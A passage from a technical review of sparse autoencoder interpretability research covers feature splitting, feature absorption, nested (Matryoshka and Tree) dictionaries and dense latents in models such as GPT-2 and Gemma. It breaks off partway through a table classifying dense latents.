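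Reconstruction latents have to be swapped in rather than added. Leask and colleagues connected every pair of latents whose similarity exceeded the threshold, then replaced the small SAE's latents in each connected group with the large SAE's latents from the same group. These swaps almost always lowered L0, so the larger SAE represented similar information with fewer active latents.

In a comparison of the two smallest SAEs, 657 of the larger one's 1,536 latents were novel. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller SAE have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. Adding the novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. An earlier analysis, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, classed about 35% of a larger SAE's latents as novel and 65% as similar to, or split from, latents in a smaller one. The novel latents fit the idea that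 wider dictionaries find rarer features.

The reconstruction latents are harder to interpret. Some were similar to several latents in the smaller SAE, as a conjunction would be. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and equally strong, the atom for "blue square" has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.707, with each, just above the threshold. A conjunction of three such properties has a similarity of 0.577 with each and would be classified as novel. The measured errors reduce the risk of this misclassification somewhat, because a redundant conjunction should make reconstruction worse. But the researchers measured this as a tendency across latents and classified each latent by the threshold alone.

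### Taking the Einstein latent apart

To look for conjunctions more directly, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions, or atoms, of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, of which about four were active per atom, so each meta-latent contributes to about 85 atoms on average.

The best-known example is a latent for Albert Einstein, which decomposes into several meta-latents, including those for scientists, Germany, famous people, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for rugby decomposes into those for sports, Ireland and words that start with R, and a latent for the Android operating system into those for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

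To test whether such decompositions make sense beyond a few examples, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents active on an atom and asked it to pick the atom's description from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 atoms, compared with 20% for random guessing. This is a fairly easy test, because the four wrong options described random latents. The descriptions "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" are enough to distinguish Einstein from an unrelated topic like rugby, but not from Max Planck.

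Leask and colleagues also compared their 2,304 meta-latents with the latents of an ordinary 3,072-latent SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations, and found high cosine similarities. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. They conclude that latents in large SAEs are often compositions of latents in smaller ones, and that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible features.

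The decompositions are far from complete, however. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions. By chance, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 6% of a random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Some of the unexplained 45% is presumably error by the meta-SAE, but some could be a component specific to Einstein.

### Why a decomposable direction need not be a composed one

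Suppose that an atom really does decompose into a few others. It may be tempting to conclude that the components are more basic, but the algebra can work equally well the other way round. Let $\mathbf{c}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ be perpendicular directions for colour and shape, with blue and red at opposite ends of $\mathbf{c}$, and square and triangle at opposite ends of $\mathbf{s}$. The atoms for a blue square and a blue triangle are

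$$\mathbf{q} = \frac{\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{s}}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \mathbf{t} = \frac{\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{s}}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbf{c} = \frac{\mathbf{q}+\mathbf{t}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

"Blue square" can be built from "blue" and "square", but "blue" can also be built from "blue square" and "blue triangle", so a meta-SAE trained on either dictionary could return the other. With more values, the two directions are no longer symmetric. For three colours and three shapes, each of the nine combinations needs two atoms from the factored dictionary, while each colour needs three from the composed one. The number of components is therefore a clue to which dictionary is factored, though a weak one when the fit is only approximate.

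Peng and colleagues worked in this opposite direction, writing a latent from a 4,096-latent SAE as a combination of latents from a 131,072-latent SAE. The small SAE's latent responds to mentions of "transform" in many senses. Its five largest positive components stood for the word "transform", the Transformers franchise, change in general, electrical transformers and geometric transformations. Seventeen components together reproduced the direction to within 5% of its squared length. Leask and colleagues instead treat the large SAE's latents as the mixtures.

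Real features may also share components because they have similar effects on the output. Bricken and colleagues suggest that such features need similar directions. If the features for Einstein and Planck both make words about physics more likely, for example, their directions may share a component. The network could still retrieve Einstein's birthplace by reading a direction specific to Einstein, and it would then be using Einstein as a unit.

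The SAE can also introduce a shared component by itself. Suppose "scientist" and "Einstein" have perpendicular directions $\mathbf{a}_1$ and $\mathbf{a}_2$, and that "Einstein" is active only when "scientist" is. On an input where the strengths are 1 and 0.5, the activation can be written in two ways:

$$1\,\mathbf{a}_1 + 0.5\,\mathbf{a}_2 = 0.5\,\mathbf{a}_1 + 0.5\,(\mathbf{a}_1+\mathbf{a}_2)$$

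On the right, the Einstein atom contains the scientist direction, although the network stores the two separately. Both latents fire on the same inputs as before. With the atoms scaled to length one, the total activation falls from 1.5 to about 1.21, so the mixed version has a smaller L1 penalty. Peng and colleagues use a more general form of this identity to explain why their theory for nested features guarantees that we can recover when a feature is active, but not its exact direction.

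*MetaSAEs* (2026) makes the opposite assumption. It proposes training an SAE and a meta-SAE together. The meta-SAE has about 9% as many latents as the main SAE, too few to memorise its atoms, so it has to find directions that many atoms share. The main SAE's loss includes a penalty for each atom that the meta-SAE reconstructs easily. If decomposable atoms are unwanted conjunctions, this should push the SAE toward separate latents for "blue" and "square". But if the network's own features overlap because they have related effects, the penalty will push the dictionary away from them.

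### Latents that persist as dictionaries grow

Peng and colleagues also compared dictionaries of different sizes, but asked how many latents in a small SAE survive in larger ones. They studied two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b (Nemotron from here on). Embedding models turn a whole text into one vector, mainly for search. For each model, the team trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million embeddings.

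Their prediction comes from a theorem they call the recovery principle. Like their uniqueness theorem, it assumes sparse features whose strengths vary freely, and it also requires any feature to occur sometimes without any other given feature. Let $p_i$ be how often feature $i$ is active, and $T(m)$ the summed frequency of every feature outside the $m$ most common. A dictionary of $m$ atoms with the right sparsity and close to the lowest possible error then recovers every feature for which

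$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on the width. The most common features should therefore appear in every sufficiently large dictionary.

The theorem guarantees that an SAE will recover only a small number of features. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, this number grows as the square root of the dictionary's width, so a dictionary 100 times wider is guaranteed to recover only ten times as many features. SAEs trained on simulated data recovered a much larger share, so the theorem seems to understate how many features they can recover.

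Peng and colleagues matched the directions in each smaller SAE one-to-one with those in every larger SAE, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They counted a direction as persistent if it had a match in every larger SAE.

| Width | Larger SAEs to match | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48.5% | 38.9% |

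The figure of about 70% at width 4,096 is hard to reconcile with the idea that every latent keeps splitting. The lower rates at 32,768, where latents need only two partners, may be due less to width than to unreliable training. When the researchers repeated the Gemini run at that width with a different random seed, only 54.5% of directions had a match, compared with 87.0% at width 4,096. More common latents were also more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

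A dense code could pass the cosine test if the conjunctions in a larger dictionary contained those in a smaller one. With fifty binary variables, a dictionary of 4,096 atoms has room for conjunctions of nine variables, and one of 131,072 has room for conjunctions of fifteen. The similarity between a larger conjunction and a smaller one it contains is $\sqrt{9/15}$, or 0.77, which counts as a match. But the sparsity objective doesn't make separate SAEs group independent variables in the same way. If each SAE grouped them arbitrarily, the similarities would usually be well below the threshold. Strong correlations between certain variables could make the groupings consistent.

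Matching latents by when they fire is a much stricter test of splitting. Suppose a latent in a small SAE fires on a fraction $p$ of inputs, and its partner in a larger SAE fires on a fraction $p'$, always on inputs where the first latent also fires. If both fractions are small and the activations are roughly equal in strength, their correlation is about $\sqrt{p'/p}$. It reaches 0.7 only if the partner fires on at least about half as many inputs. A partner that added six binary conditions, each halving the inputs, would fire on one sixty-fourth as many, for a correlation of about 0.13. Peng and colleagues required a correlation of 0.7, and 59.7% of Gemini latents and 66.4% of Nemotron latents at width 4,096 persisted. Most of these latents therefore did not become steadily narrower in the larger dictionaries.

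The latents that persist in larger dictionaries could still represent combinations of the properties the model computes with. In the imagined model that draws animals, a latent for giraffes might appear at every dictionary width because giraffes form a distinct cluster in the data, even though the model computes with furriness and size. Persistence is evidence against latents splitting endlessly into finer ones, but a dense code could also produce persistent latents if the data occupy a limited number of combinations.

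It also concerns only a small part of the largest dictionary. The 2,974 Gemini directions that persist from width 4,096 are a little over 2% of the 131,072 atoms in the largest SAE, and those that persist from width 32,768 are about 12%. Many of the remaining atoms could be conjunctions without affecting these results. Leask and colleagues instead asked what the larger dictionary's latents are made of, so the rates of survival and composition can both be high.

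Peng and colleagues found that as width increased, the SAEs kept a similar number of latents that fire often and added a long tail of rarer ones. By contrast, when they used k-means clustering to divide the same embeddings into more clusters, the clusters simply became smaller. They caution that the width and $k$ of an SAE partly determine how often its latents can fire, so this comparison is only suggestive.

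For each embedding model, they also made five training sets, including one built from Wikipedia-based sources and one without them, and trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on each. Between 26% and 59% of latent directions matched from one SAE to another, compared with at most 15% of principal components (median 1%). Stable latents are thus not simply the directions in which the data vary most. However, principal components are a lenient baseline because their exact directions can change a great deal when several of them have similar variances. A clustering method might also find the same clusters in different data, even without atomic features.

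### Parent features that disappear and return

If a wide enough dictionary contains both broad and narrow features, then a broad latent that splits should reappear as the dictionary gets wider. Peng and colleagues looked for this in three hierarchies with known labels: the first letters of English words, the countries and continents of cities, and the classification of species. For each label, they chose the single latent that detected it best and tested it on held-out examples. On average, detection at every level of each hierarchy was best at one of the two largest widths.

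For some labels, the progression was not smooth. The table tracks the Gemini latent chosen for words that begin with "a" and shows, for each two-letter beginning, the share of words on which it fires.

| Width | k | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At width 2,048, separate latents activated instead of the general "a" latent on most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as". Each separate latent's direction combined a component for its own two letters with a smaller one for "a". At width 131,072, the dictionary again had a general "a" latent, alongside separate latents for the two-letter beginnings.

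Peng and colleagues explain this with a family of three features, "pet", "cat" and "dog". Suppose every animal in the data is a pet and either a cat or a dog, and every active feature has strength 1. With one atom for the family, the SAE does best with a mixture that is mostly "pet". With two atoms, it can use "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", which reconstruct every animal with one active latent, but then no latent fires for all pets. With three atoms, it can learn "pet", "cat" and "dog", but every animal then needs two active latents.

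The third atom alone is therefore not enough. If the sparsity setting allows only one active latent per family, the two mixed atoms remain the better choice at any width. In the experiments, $k$ rose from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew, and when the researchers used $k = 128$ for smaller SAEs as well, the temporary loss of "a" disappeared. They suggest that feature splitting may result mainly from setting $k$ too low. (They retrained only three of the smaller widths, and 2,048 was not one of them.)

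This could explain much of the disagreement with Leask and colleagues, whose GPT-2 SAEs grew 128-fold in width while L0 stayed between 35 and 44. On Peng and colleagues' account, those large SAEs had too few active latents, so they should contain mixtures. The models also differ, and a vector that summarises a whole text may be organised differently from one token's activation in the middle of a language model. Nobody has yet run both analyses on the same activations while varying width and L0 separately.

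Such an experiment still might not distinguish a sparse code from a dense one, because both accounts predict that a parent feature returns when $k$ rises. In the calculation for fifty dense binary variables, conjunctions also lose their advantage once $k$ is large enough for one active atom per variable. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies. If so, a split hierarchy is not evidence that the network fails to encode a hierarchy. A hierarchy can survive under the conditions of Peng and colleagues' theorem, but those conditions include exactly the right sparsity.

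The letter experiment is also a limited test of atomic features. A latent for words beginning with "ab" could be a narrower feature under "a" or a conjunction of "the first letter is a" and "the second letter is b". Peng and colleagues did not look for latents that detect the second letter alone, so their results do not distinguish these possibilities.

### Splitting without a meaningful distinction

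In the examples so far, each piece of a split latent has a recognisable meaning. Shi and colleagues point out that splitting can also improve the training objective without recovering any additional features. One sign of this would be that the number of latents keeps rising after they already account for all the network's variables.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested whether the measured number of features rises with dictionary size in networks with 64 hidden neurons. The networks were trained on three tasks, each of which was to determine whether an odd number of four bits were on. The SAEs had between half and sixteen times as many latents as the network had neurons. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or more, the number of features levelled off as the dictionaries grew, while at 0.01 it kept rising, which the paper attributes to feature splitting. At 10, the penalty suppressed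 the features entirely. The splitting in these networks was caused by too little sparsity, whereas the letter latents split when $k$ was too small, which makes the code too sparse. A plateau is also ambiguous. Four bits have only sixteen combinations, so the number of features would eventually level off even if the latents represented combinations.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) provides the clearest case in a real language model. It studies GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Three variables describe each sentence: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first. All three have a value in every sentence, so within this dataset they form a small dense code.

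Unusually, there is good evidence that these variables describe what the model does. Makelov and colleagues built a factored dictionary by averaging the activations of all sentences that share a value, such as those where "Mary" is the other name. The dictionary approximated the activations well with three active atoms per sentence. At least 80% of the time, replacing one atom with another changed the model's prediction in the same way as replacing the whole activation with that of a suitably altered sentence.

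The researchers then trained SAEs on the same sentences. The order of the names has only two values, but in one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), the SAEs consistently split it into ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small set of sentences with the same order, and the sets barely overlapped. The researchers found no clear meaning in these latents. SAEs trained with other random seeds or on other sets of sentences found similar latents more often than chance would explain, so they were not purely accidents of training.

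Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect with data from two round Gaussian clouds. The natural description would use two latents, one for each cloud, but the researchers could construct SAEs with many more latents and a lower total loss, whatever the L1 coefficient and even with unlimited data. Presumably, latents that each cover part of a cloud can reproduce some of the variation within it, much as latents can tile a curve. The researchers note that the split does not necessarily mean the SAE has failed, since a two-valued variable may not belong to the sparsest description of the activations. But changing the order of the names inside the model involves many SAE latents, compared with one atom in the factored dictionary.

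## Feature absorption

Feature absorption is harder to notice than complete splitting, where an analyst can see that the general latent is gone. In absorption, the general latent remains and is easy to name, but it does not fire on some inputs that fit its name.

### How a child latent takes over its parent

Let $p$ be the direction of a parent feature, such as "starts with S", and $c$ the direction of a child feature that occurs only with it, such as the word "short". If both have length one and strength 1, the layer produces either $p$ or $p + c$. Two dictionaries reconstruct both activations exactly:

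| Activation | Latents active with atoms $p$ and $c$ | Latents active with atoms $p$ and $p + c$ |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | Parent | Parent |
| $p + c$ | Parent and child | Child only |

The second dictionary lowers L0 from 2 to 1 whenever the child is present. A ReLU encoder can implement this dictionary if the two directions are perpendicular. The parent latent's encoder direction is $p - c$, whose dot product is 1 with $p$ and 0 with $p + c$.

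Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect and proved that the L1 penalty falls steadily as absorption increases. In the proof, the child's atom is $c + \delta p$ and the parent latent's encoder direction is $p - \delta c$. Reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, while the total activation on $p + c$ is $2 - \delta$. The proof allows the child's atom to be longer than one. If the SAE holds atoms at length one, the total becomes $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls as $\delta$ rises to 1, but only to 1.41 instead of 1.

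Their toy model has four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. Feature 0 is active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made feature 1 occur only with feature 0, without changing how often either was active. The latent for feature 0 kept the right decoder direction but stopped firing when feature 1 was present, and the decoder direction of the latent for feature 1 became the sum of the two feature directions. The other two latents were unaffected.

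Absorption became partial when the parent's strength varied. With both features at strength 1, the child latent had an activation of 1.27 and the parent latent only 0.22, and the parent latent stopped activating once the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. The child's atom contains a fixed amount of the parent direction, so the parent latent supplies the rest. Absorption also occurred without a strict hierarchy. When the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent still lost about a third of its activation on inputs with both.

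The effect also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty and fixes the average number of active latents across a batch of inputs. The data had 12 features, with 2.14 active on average, but the SAE could use an average of only two latents per input. Absorption reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.9, which is within the limit. This experiment therefore doesn't show whether a BatchTopK SAE would absorb features if it could use enough latents to represent them all separately.

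*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* gives a more general result about which pairs of latents can coexist at a minimum of the L1 objective. Roughly, while one latent is off, the other must still vary over enough of its range. A latent for labradors is always off when the latent for dogs is off, so the pair fails this condition unless the two atoms are identical. Absorption avoids the problem by turning "dog" into "dog, but not a labrador", which makes the two latents mutually exclusive.

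The paper reports no violations among about 3,700 latents of a public SAE for GPT-2 Small on the kind of text used in training. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on code, and they tended to be hierarchical. For instance, one latent for French loan words fired throughout French text, including every time a certain grammatical latent did. The lack of nested latents on ordinary text follows from the training objective.

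### First letters in Gemma

Chanin and colleagues needed a parent feature with known labels to look for absorption in a real model, so they chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few worked examples followed by a word whose first letter it had to name, and recorded the activations at that word. They then trained linear classifiers, or probes, on these activations to find a direction for each letter. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

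One latent in layer 3 looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its atom had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe direction for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Zeroing this latent reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than zeroing any other. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the S direction from the latent's contribution before zeroing it.

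Measuring how often this happens requires separating absorption from harmless splits, such as one latent for capital L and another for lowercase l. The researchers used k-sparse probes, which are classifiers restricted to the $k$ most useful latents. If one more latent raised the F1 score by over 0.03, they counted it as part of a split and added it to the letter's main latents. They then collected the words that the ordinary probe classified correctly but on which every main latent was silent. A word counted as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect on the answer had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and led the next latent by at least 1.0 in its effect on the letter's score. The absorption rate is

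$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate varied widely between letters and rose with dictionary width and sparsity. None of the SAEs detected letters as well as the probes did. SAEs with a low L0 tended to learn letter latents that were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while those with a high L0 caught more words but made more false detections.

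The rate is probably an underestimate, because it excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, where the model has already moved the letter to the position at which it will answer. Later versions avoid this problem by measuring contributions to the probe direction directly. For example, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts full absorption when the main latents do not fire and another latent accounts for at least 40% of the activation's projection onto the probe. Unlike the original rate, such a score does not show that the absorbed component affects the model's answer.

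### Why dense variables are exposed

Absorption is weak evidence against the sparsity assumption. In the four-feature toy model, an average of only 0.4 features are active per input, and every feature is a linear direction. The trouble comes from hierarchy, which violates the richness condition in Peng and colleagues' theorem, since a child never appears without its parent. (Plascencia's nested features never merged, but those SAEs hadn't recovered the separate features either.)

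A hole in a latent, where it fails to fire on some examples of its concept, can also have two explanations. Suppose an SAE's "blue" latent does not fire on blue squares, but another latent does. The network may have a real feature for blue squares, as it plausibly does for the word "short", or the SAE may have combined separate colour and shape features into one latent. The blue latent has the same hole in both cases, so the hole alone can't distinguish them.

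Dense variables are nonetheless especially easy to absorb. Take any specific feature $c$, and let $\pi$ be the share of its appearances in which $p$ is also present. If the atom for $c$ becomes $p + c$, the SAE saves one active latent when both are present. When $c$ appears without $p$, it needs an additional latent to subtract $p$. The average saving per appearance of $c$ is

$$\pi - (1 - \pi) = 2\pi - 1$$

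so absorption lowers L0 whenever $\pi$ is above one half. (With an L1 penalty and atoms of length one, partial absorption also starts to pay at one half, and complete absorption is best above about 0.85.)

For a rare parent, few features meet this condition. If 10% of words start with S, an unrelated feature has $\pi = 0.1$, and absorbing "starts with S" into it would be wasteful. But if $p$ is on for 80% of inputs, an unrelated feature has $\pi = 0.8$, and absorbing $p$ into it saves 0.6 active latents on average each time the feature appears, so almost every specific latent is a candidate.

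The SAE can also represent such a variable with its bias. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues point out that the bias acts like a feature that is always on, so it is in a hierarchy with every other feature. If $p$ has the same strength on every input, the bias can supply it without changing the other latents.

This doesn't work as well for a variable with two common values. Suppose half of all text is formal and half is informal, and exactly one latent per token represents the word. Half of the words occur in formal text 90% of the time, and the other half in informal text 90% of the time. Each word's atom can include the direction for its usual register, so separate register latents are needed only for the exceptions, such as slang in a legal document. The two kinds of exception each cover 5% of tokens, and a ReLU latent can detect either kind.

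The layer carries a variable that is informative on every token, but the SAE represents it with two rare latents and a small addition to each of thousands of word atoms. An analyst looking for latents that fire on a large share of tokens wouldn't find it. Absorption needs no extra atoms, unlike composing "formal" with every word, so a narrow dictionary doesn't prevent it.

The example assumes that exactly one word latent is active per token. If five active latents each contained the full register direction, their sum would contain five times too much of it, so each could carry only a share. Latents for single words avoid this problem, and the absorbing latents in Gemma were often roughly of this kind. But the letter experiments can't show how much absorption affects dense variables in practice, because any given initial letter occurs in only a minority of words.

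### Training dictionaries to keep general latents

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, trains several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add up the reconstruction errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. In their main experiment, $m$ took five values from 2,048 to 65,536. If the parent latent is in the innermost dictionary and the child latent is not, the innermost dictionary's squared error on the input $p + c$ is 1 when the parent latent fires and 2 when it doesn't. Keeping the parent latent off still means one fewer active latent, but it now increases the reconstruction loss.

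They compared the result with a BatchTopK SAE of the same width on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The scores below are for an average of 40 active latents.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs were also better at isolating individual concepts, and most of their scores held steady or improved as the dictionary grew. Training took about 50% longer with five nested dictionaries.

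The innermost dictionary of a Matryoshka SAE is a narrow SAE, so it is prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues note that hedging adds some of the child direction to the parent's encoder, whereas absorption subtracts it, so the two can partly cancel. Their modified Matryoshka SAE gives the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. On Gemma, multiplying the weight by about 0.75 at each step inward improved most scores over both the standard Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary SAE, while absorption stayed low. The researchers don't expect a single set of weights to balance the two effects for every feature.

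Keeping the parent may also make the SAE drop its children sooner. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, confusingly use "absorption" for this reverse case, in which a shared parent direction replaces its children. Suppose that $k$ children of one family are active, each with its own component of length $\alpha$ besides the shared direction. With an L0 penalty of $\lambda$ per latent, separate children cost $\lambda k$, while the parent alone costs $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$ because it leaves out all the children's own components. The parent alone is cheaper when

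$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

They argue that if Matryoshka training fixes the parent's atom in the innermost dictionary, the threshold falls to $\alpha^2$, which is half as high when two children are active. The argument is heuristic, but their synthetic experiments agree with it.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat et al., 2026) builds the hierarchy into the encoder. Each latent below the top level has one assigned parent and can fire only if that parent fires. A child therefore can't replace its own parent, though a latent elsewhere in the tree still could. The training loss also adds up errors level by level, as in a Matryoshka SAE. During training, the method periodically moves latents that have stopped firing to parents where more detail is needed.

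On GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and much less than TopK SAEs, and they reconstructed activations better than either. In tests at different widths, Tree SAEs had less absorption than Matryoshka SAEs in small dictionaries and about as much in large ones. But the rigid tree structure leaves many latents that never fire, and some parent–child pairs are still unrelated in meaning.

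Dense latents are a particular problem when looking for hierarchies. A common test calls one latent the parent of another if it is active nearly every time the other is. Cao and colleagues found a latent with no clear meaning that fired on 20% of tokens and passed this test perfectly as the parent of many unrelated latents. They therefore also require the parent's atom to point partly along the direction of the child's concept, as estimated by a probe. This would reject a dense variable that is merely active at the same time as the child, but it might accept one if correlation has mixed its direction into that of the child's concept, as with register in the example above.

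### Variables that cross instead of nesting

Colour and shape aren't nested, since a blue object can be any shape and a square can be any colour. Such variables easily meet the condition in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, because "square" varies over its full range whether or not "blue" is on. But the condition is necessary, not sufficient. For two variables that take the values +1 and −1, the factored dictionary meets it but isn't a minimum, because rotating both atoms by a small angle $\theta$ lowers the L1 total from 2 to $2\cos\theta$.

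A Matryoshka SAE can help here because its innermost dictionary is narrow, not because the variables form a hierarchy. With two latents and a bias, the sparsest exact reconstruction of the four coloured shapes is the factored one. The bias supplies a red triangle, one latent changes red to blue, and the other changes triangle to square. With a third latent, the SAE can give each of the other three objects its own atom, which lowers the average L0 from 1 to 0.75. The innermost dictionary must therefore be too small to give each combination its own latent. If it had nothing else to represent, a dictionary with 2,048 latents could encode fifty binary variables in blocks of about eight, with one latent for each combination within a block. Shrinking the dictionary further would make hedging worse.

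Bussmann and colleagues report less composition in Matryoshka SAEs, measured by the average similarity between each atom and its nearest neighbour. That may be right for many features in Gemma, but this measure, like the similarity measure in *Sparse but Wrong*, can miss composed pairs of binary variables.

An explicit tree is a poor fit for crossing variables such as colour and shape. Nesting them puts one variable above the other, for example "blue" and "red" at the top with separate latents for "square" and "triangle" under each. Colour then has its own latents, but no single latent fires for all squares. This tree uses six latents instead of four, and a full tree for ten binary variables needs 2,046 instead of 20. A Tree SAE could also put all the variables at the top level, where no latent depends on another, but the ordinary pressure to compose them would then return.

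## Dense latents and continuous variables

Colour and shape have a few fixed values, but many variables that a language model might encode at every token are continuous, such as the distance from the start of the sentence or the model's confidence in its next word. An SAE can spread such a variable over the atoms of other latents by absorption. It can also represent the variable with separate latents, in two main ways.

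If the variable moves activations back and forth along a straight line, the SAE needs an atom for each direction. Let $v$ be the variable's distance from its average, and let the bias supply the average. Two latents with opposite atoms are then enough:

$$f_+ = \text{ReLU}(v), \qquad f_- = \text{ReLU}(-v), \qquad v = f_+ - f_-$$

Only one of the two latents fires at a time. If $v$ is above its average as often as below, each latent fires on half of all tokens. A JumpReLU threshold lowers this share. For a Gaussian $v$ with variance one, each latent fires on 31% of tokens with a threshold of 0.5, and on 16% with a threshold of 1.

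If the variable's values lie along a curve, the SAE can instead tile the curve with many latents that each fire on a short stretch. On a circle of radius one, a latent whose encoder direction points at one spot and whose bias is $-\cos w$ fires only within an angle $w$ of that spot. This doesn't work on a straight line, because a ReLU latent can't fire only on medium values. Each latent can fire rarely even when the variable always has a value. If 40 latents tile the curve and two fire at a time, each fires on 5% of tokens on average, so a search for dense latents would miss them.

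### Removing the dense subspace and retraining

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether dense latents are a by-product of SAE training or reflect something that is nearly always present in the activations. It uses the usual threshold, counting a latent as dense if it activates on more than 10% of tokens.

They first trained a TopK SAE on the activations of layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, and found the subspace that its dense latents span. They then removed that subspace from every activation and trained a second SAE on what remained. As a control, they trained a third SAE after instead removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. With dictionaries of both 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the SAE trained without the dense subspace formed virtually no dense latents, while the control still had them. Training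 the original SAEs for longer didn't reduce the number of dense latents, which levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, new ones should have appeared after the old ones were removed. The result rules this out fairly convincingly, but the control matches only the number of latents removed. Dense latents probably account for much more of the variance, so the control may have removed a less important part of the activations. Removing a subspace that accounts for the same variance would be a stricter comparison.

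The experiment also doesn't distinguish a dense variable from a collection of sparse ones. Suppose 50 independent features, each active on 1% of tokens, share a component along one direction. At least one of them is active on $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or 39%, of tokens, so a latent for the shared direction would be dense. Removing the direction and retraining would eliminate the latent, just as in the experiment. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy sums of this kind, and say that distinguishing them from true dense features is an open problem.

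### Opposite pairs

Dense latents often come in the opposite pairs that a variable on a straight line would require. To measure this, Sun and colleagues define an antipodality score for each latent $i$:

$$s_i = \max_{j \ne i}\; \text{sim}\!\left(e_i, e_j\right)\cdot \text{sim}\!\left(d_i, d_j\right)$$

Here $e$ and $d$ are the encoder and decoder directions, and sim is cosine similarity. If another latent's encoder and decoder directions are both exactly opposite, the score is $(-1)\times(-1) = 1$. A perpendicular latent contributes zero. Two identical latents would also score 1, but the researchers checked that high scores occurred only when both similarities were close to −1.

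Most dense latents scored above 0.9, particularly those that fire on more than 30% of tokens. The researchers found the same trend in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, in several layers, and in both GPT-2 and Gemma. An analyst who counts latents therefore counts many of these directions twice.

Latents with opposite directions aren't necessarily dense, since a network can also store two rare features as an antipodal pair. If they are dense, the network still may not use their direction as a variable, because dense opposite pairs can reconstruct a layer even when the SAE has found none of the layer's features.

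An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), found that SAEs started from different random seeds learned much the same dense subspace but different latents within it. We would expect this from the rotation ambiguity of dense codes, where many sets of axes describe the same data about equally well. The paper also found that dense latents resemble the SAE's bias unusually closely, which would make sense if the bias supplies the average of a variable and a dense latent supplies its departures from that average.

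Sun and colleagues likewise warn that dense latents may span the network's dense variables without aligning with them. For example, a latent might follow a mixture of position in the sentence and position in the paragraph, and an analyst might dismiss it as noise.

### Six classes of dense latents

To find out what dense latents do, the researchers examined one public Gemma Scope SAE, with about 16,000 latents, for each layer of Gemma 2 2B. They used automatic tests to sort the dense latents into six classes.

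| Class | Test for membership |
|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation above 0.4 in size with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text |
| Context-binding | Over 75% of the topic changes caused by steering are in the intended direction |
| Nullspace | More than 0.2 of the encoder direction lies where it hardly affects the next-token scores |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it promotes or suppresses most start with the same character |
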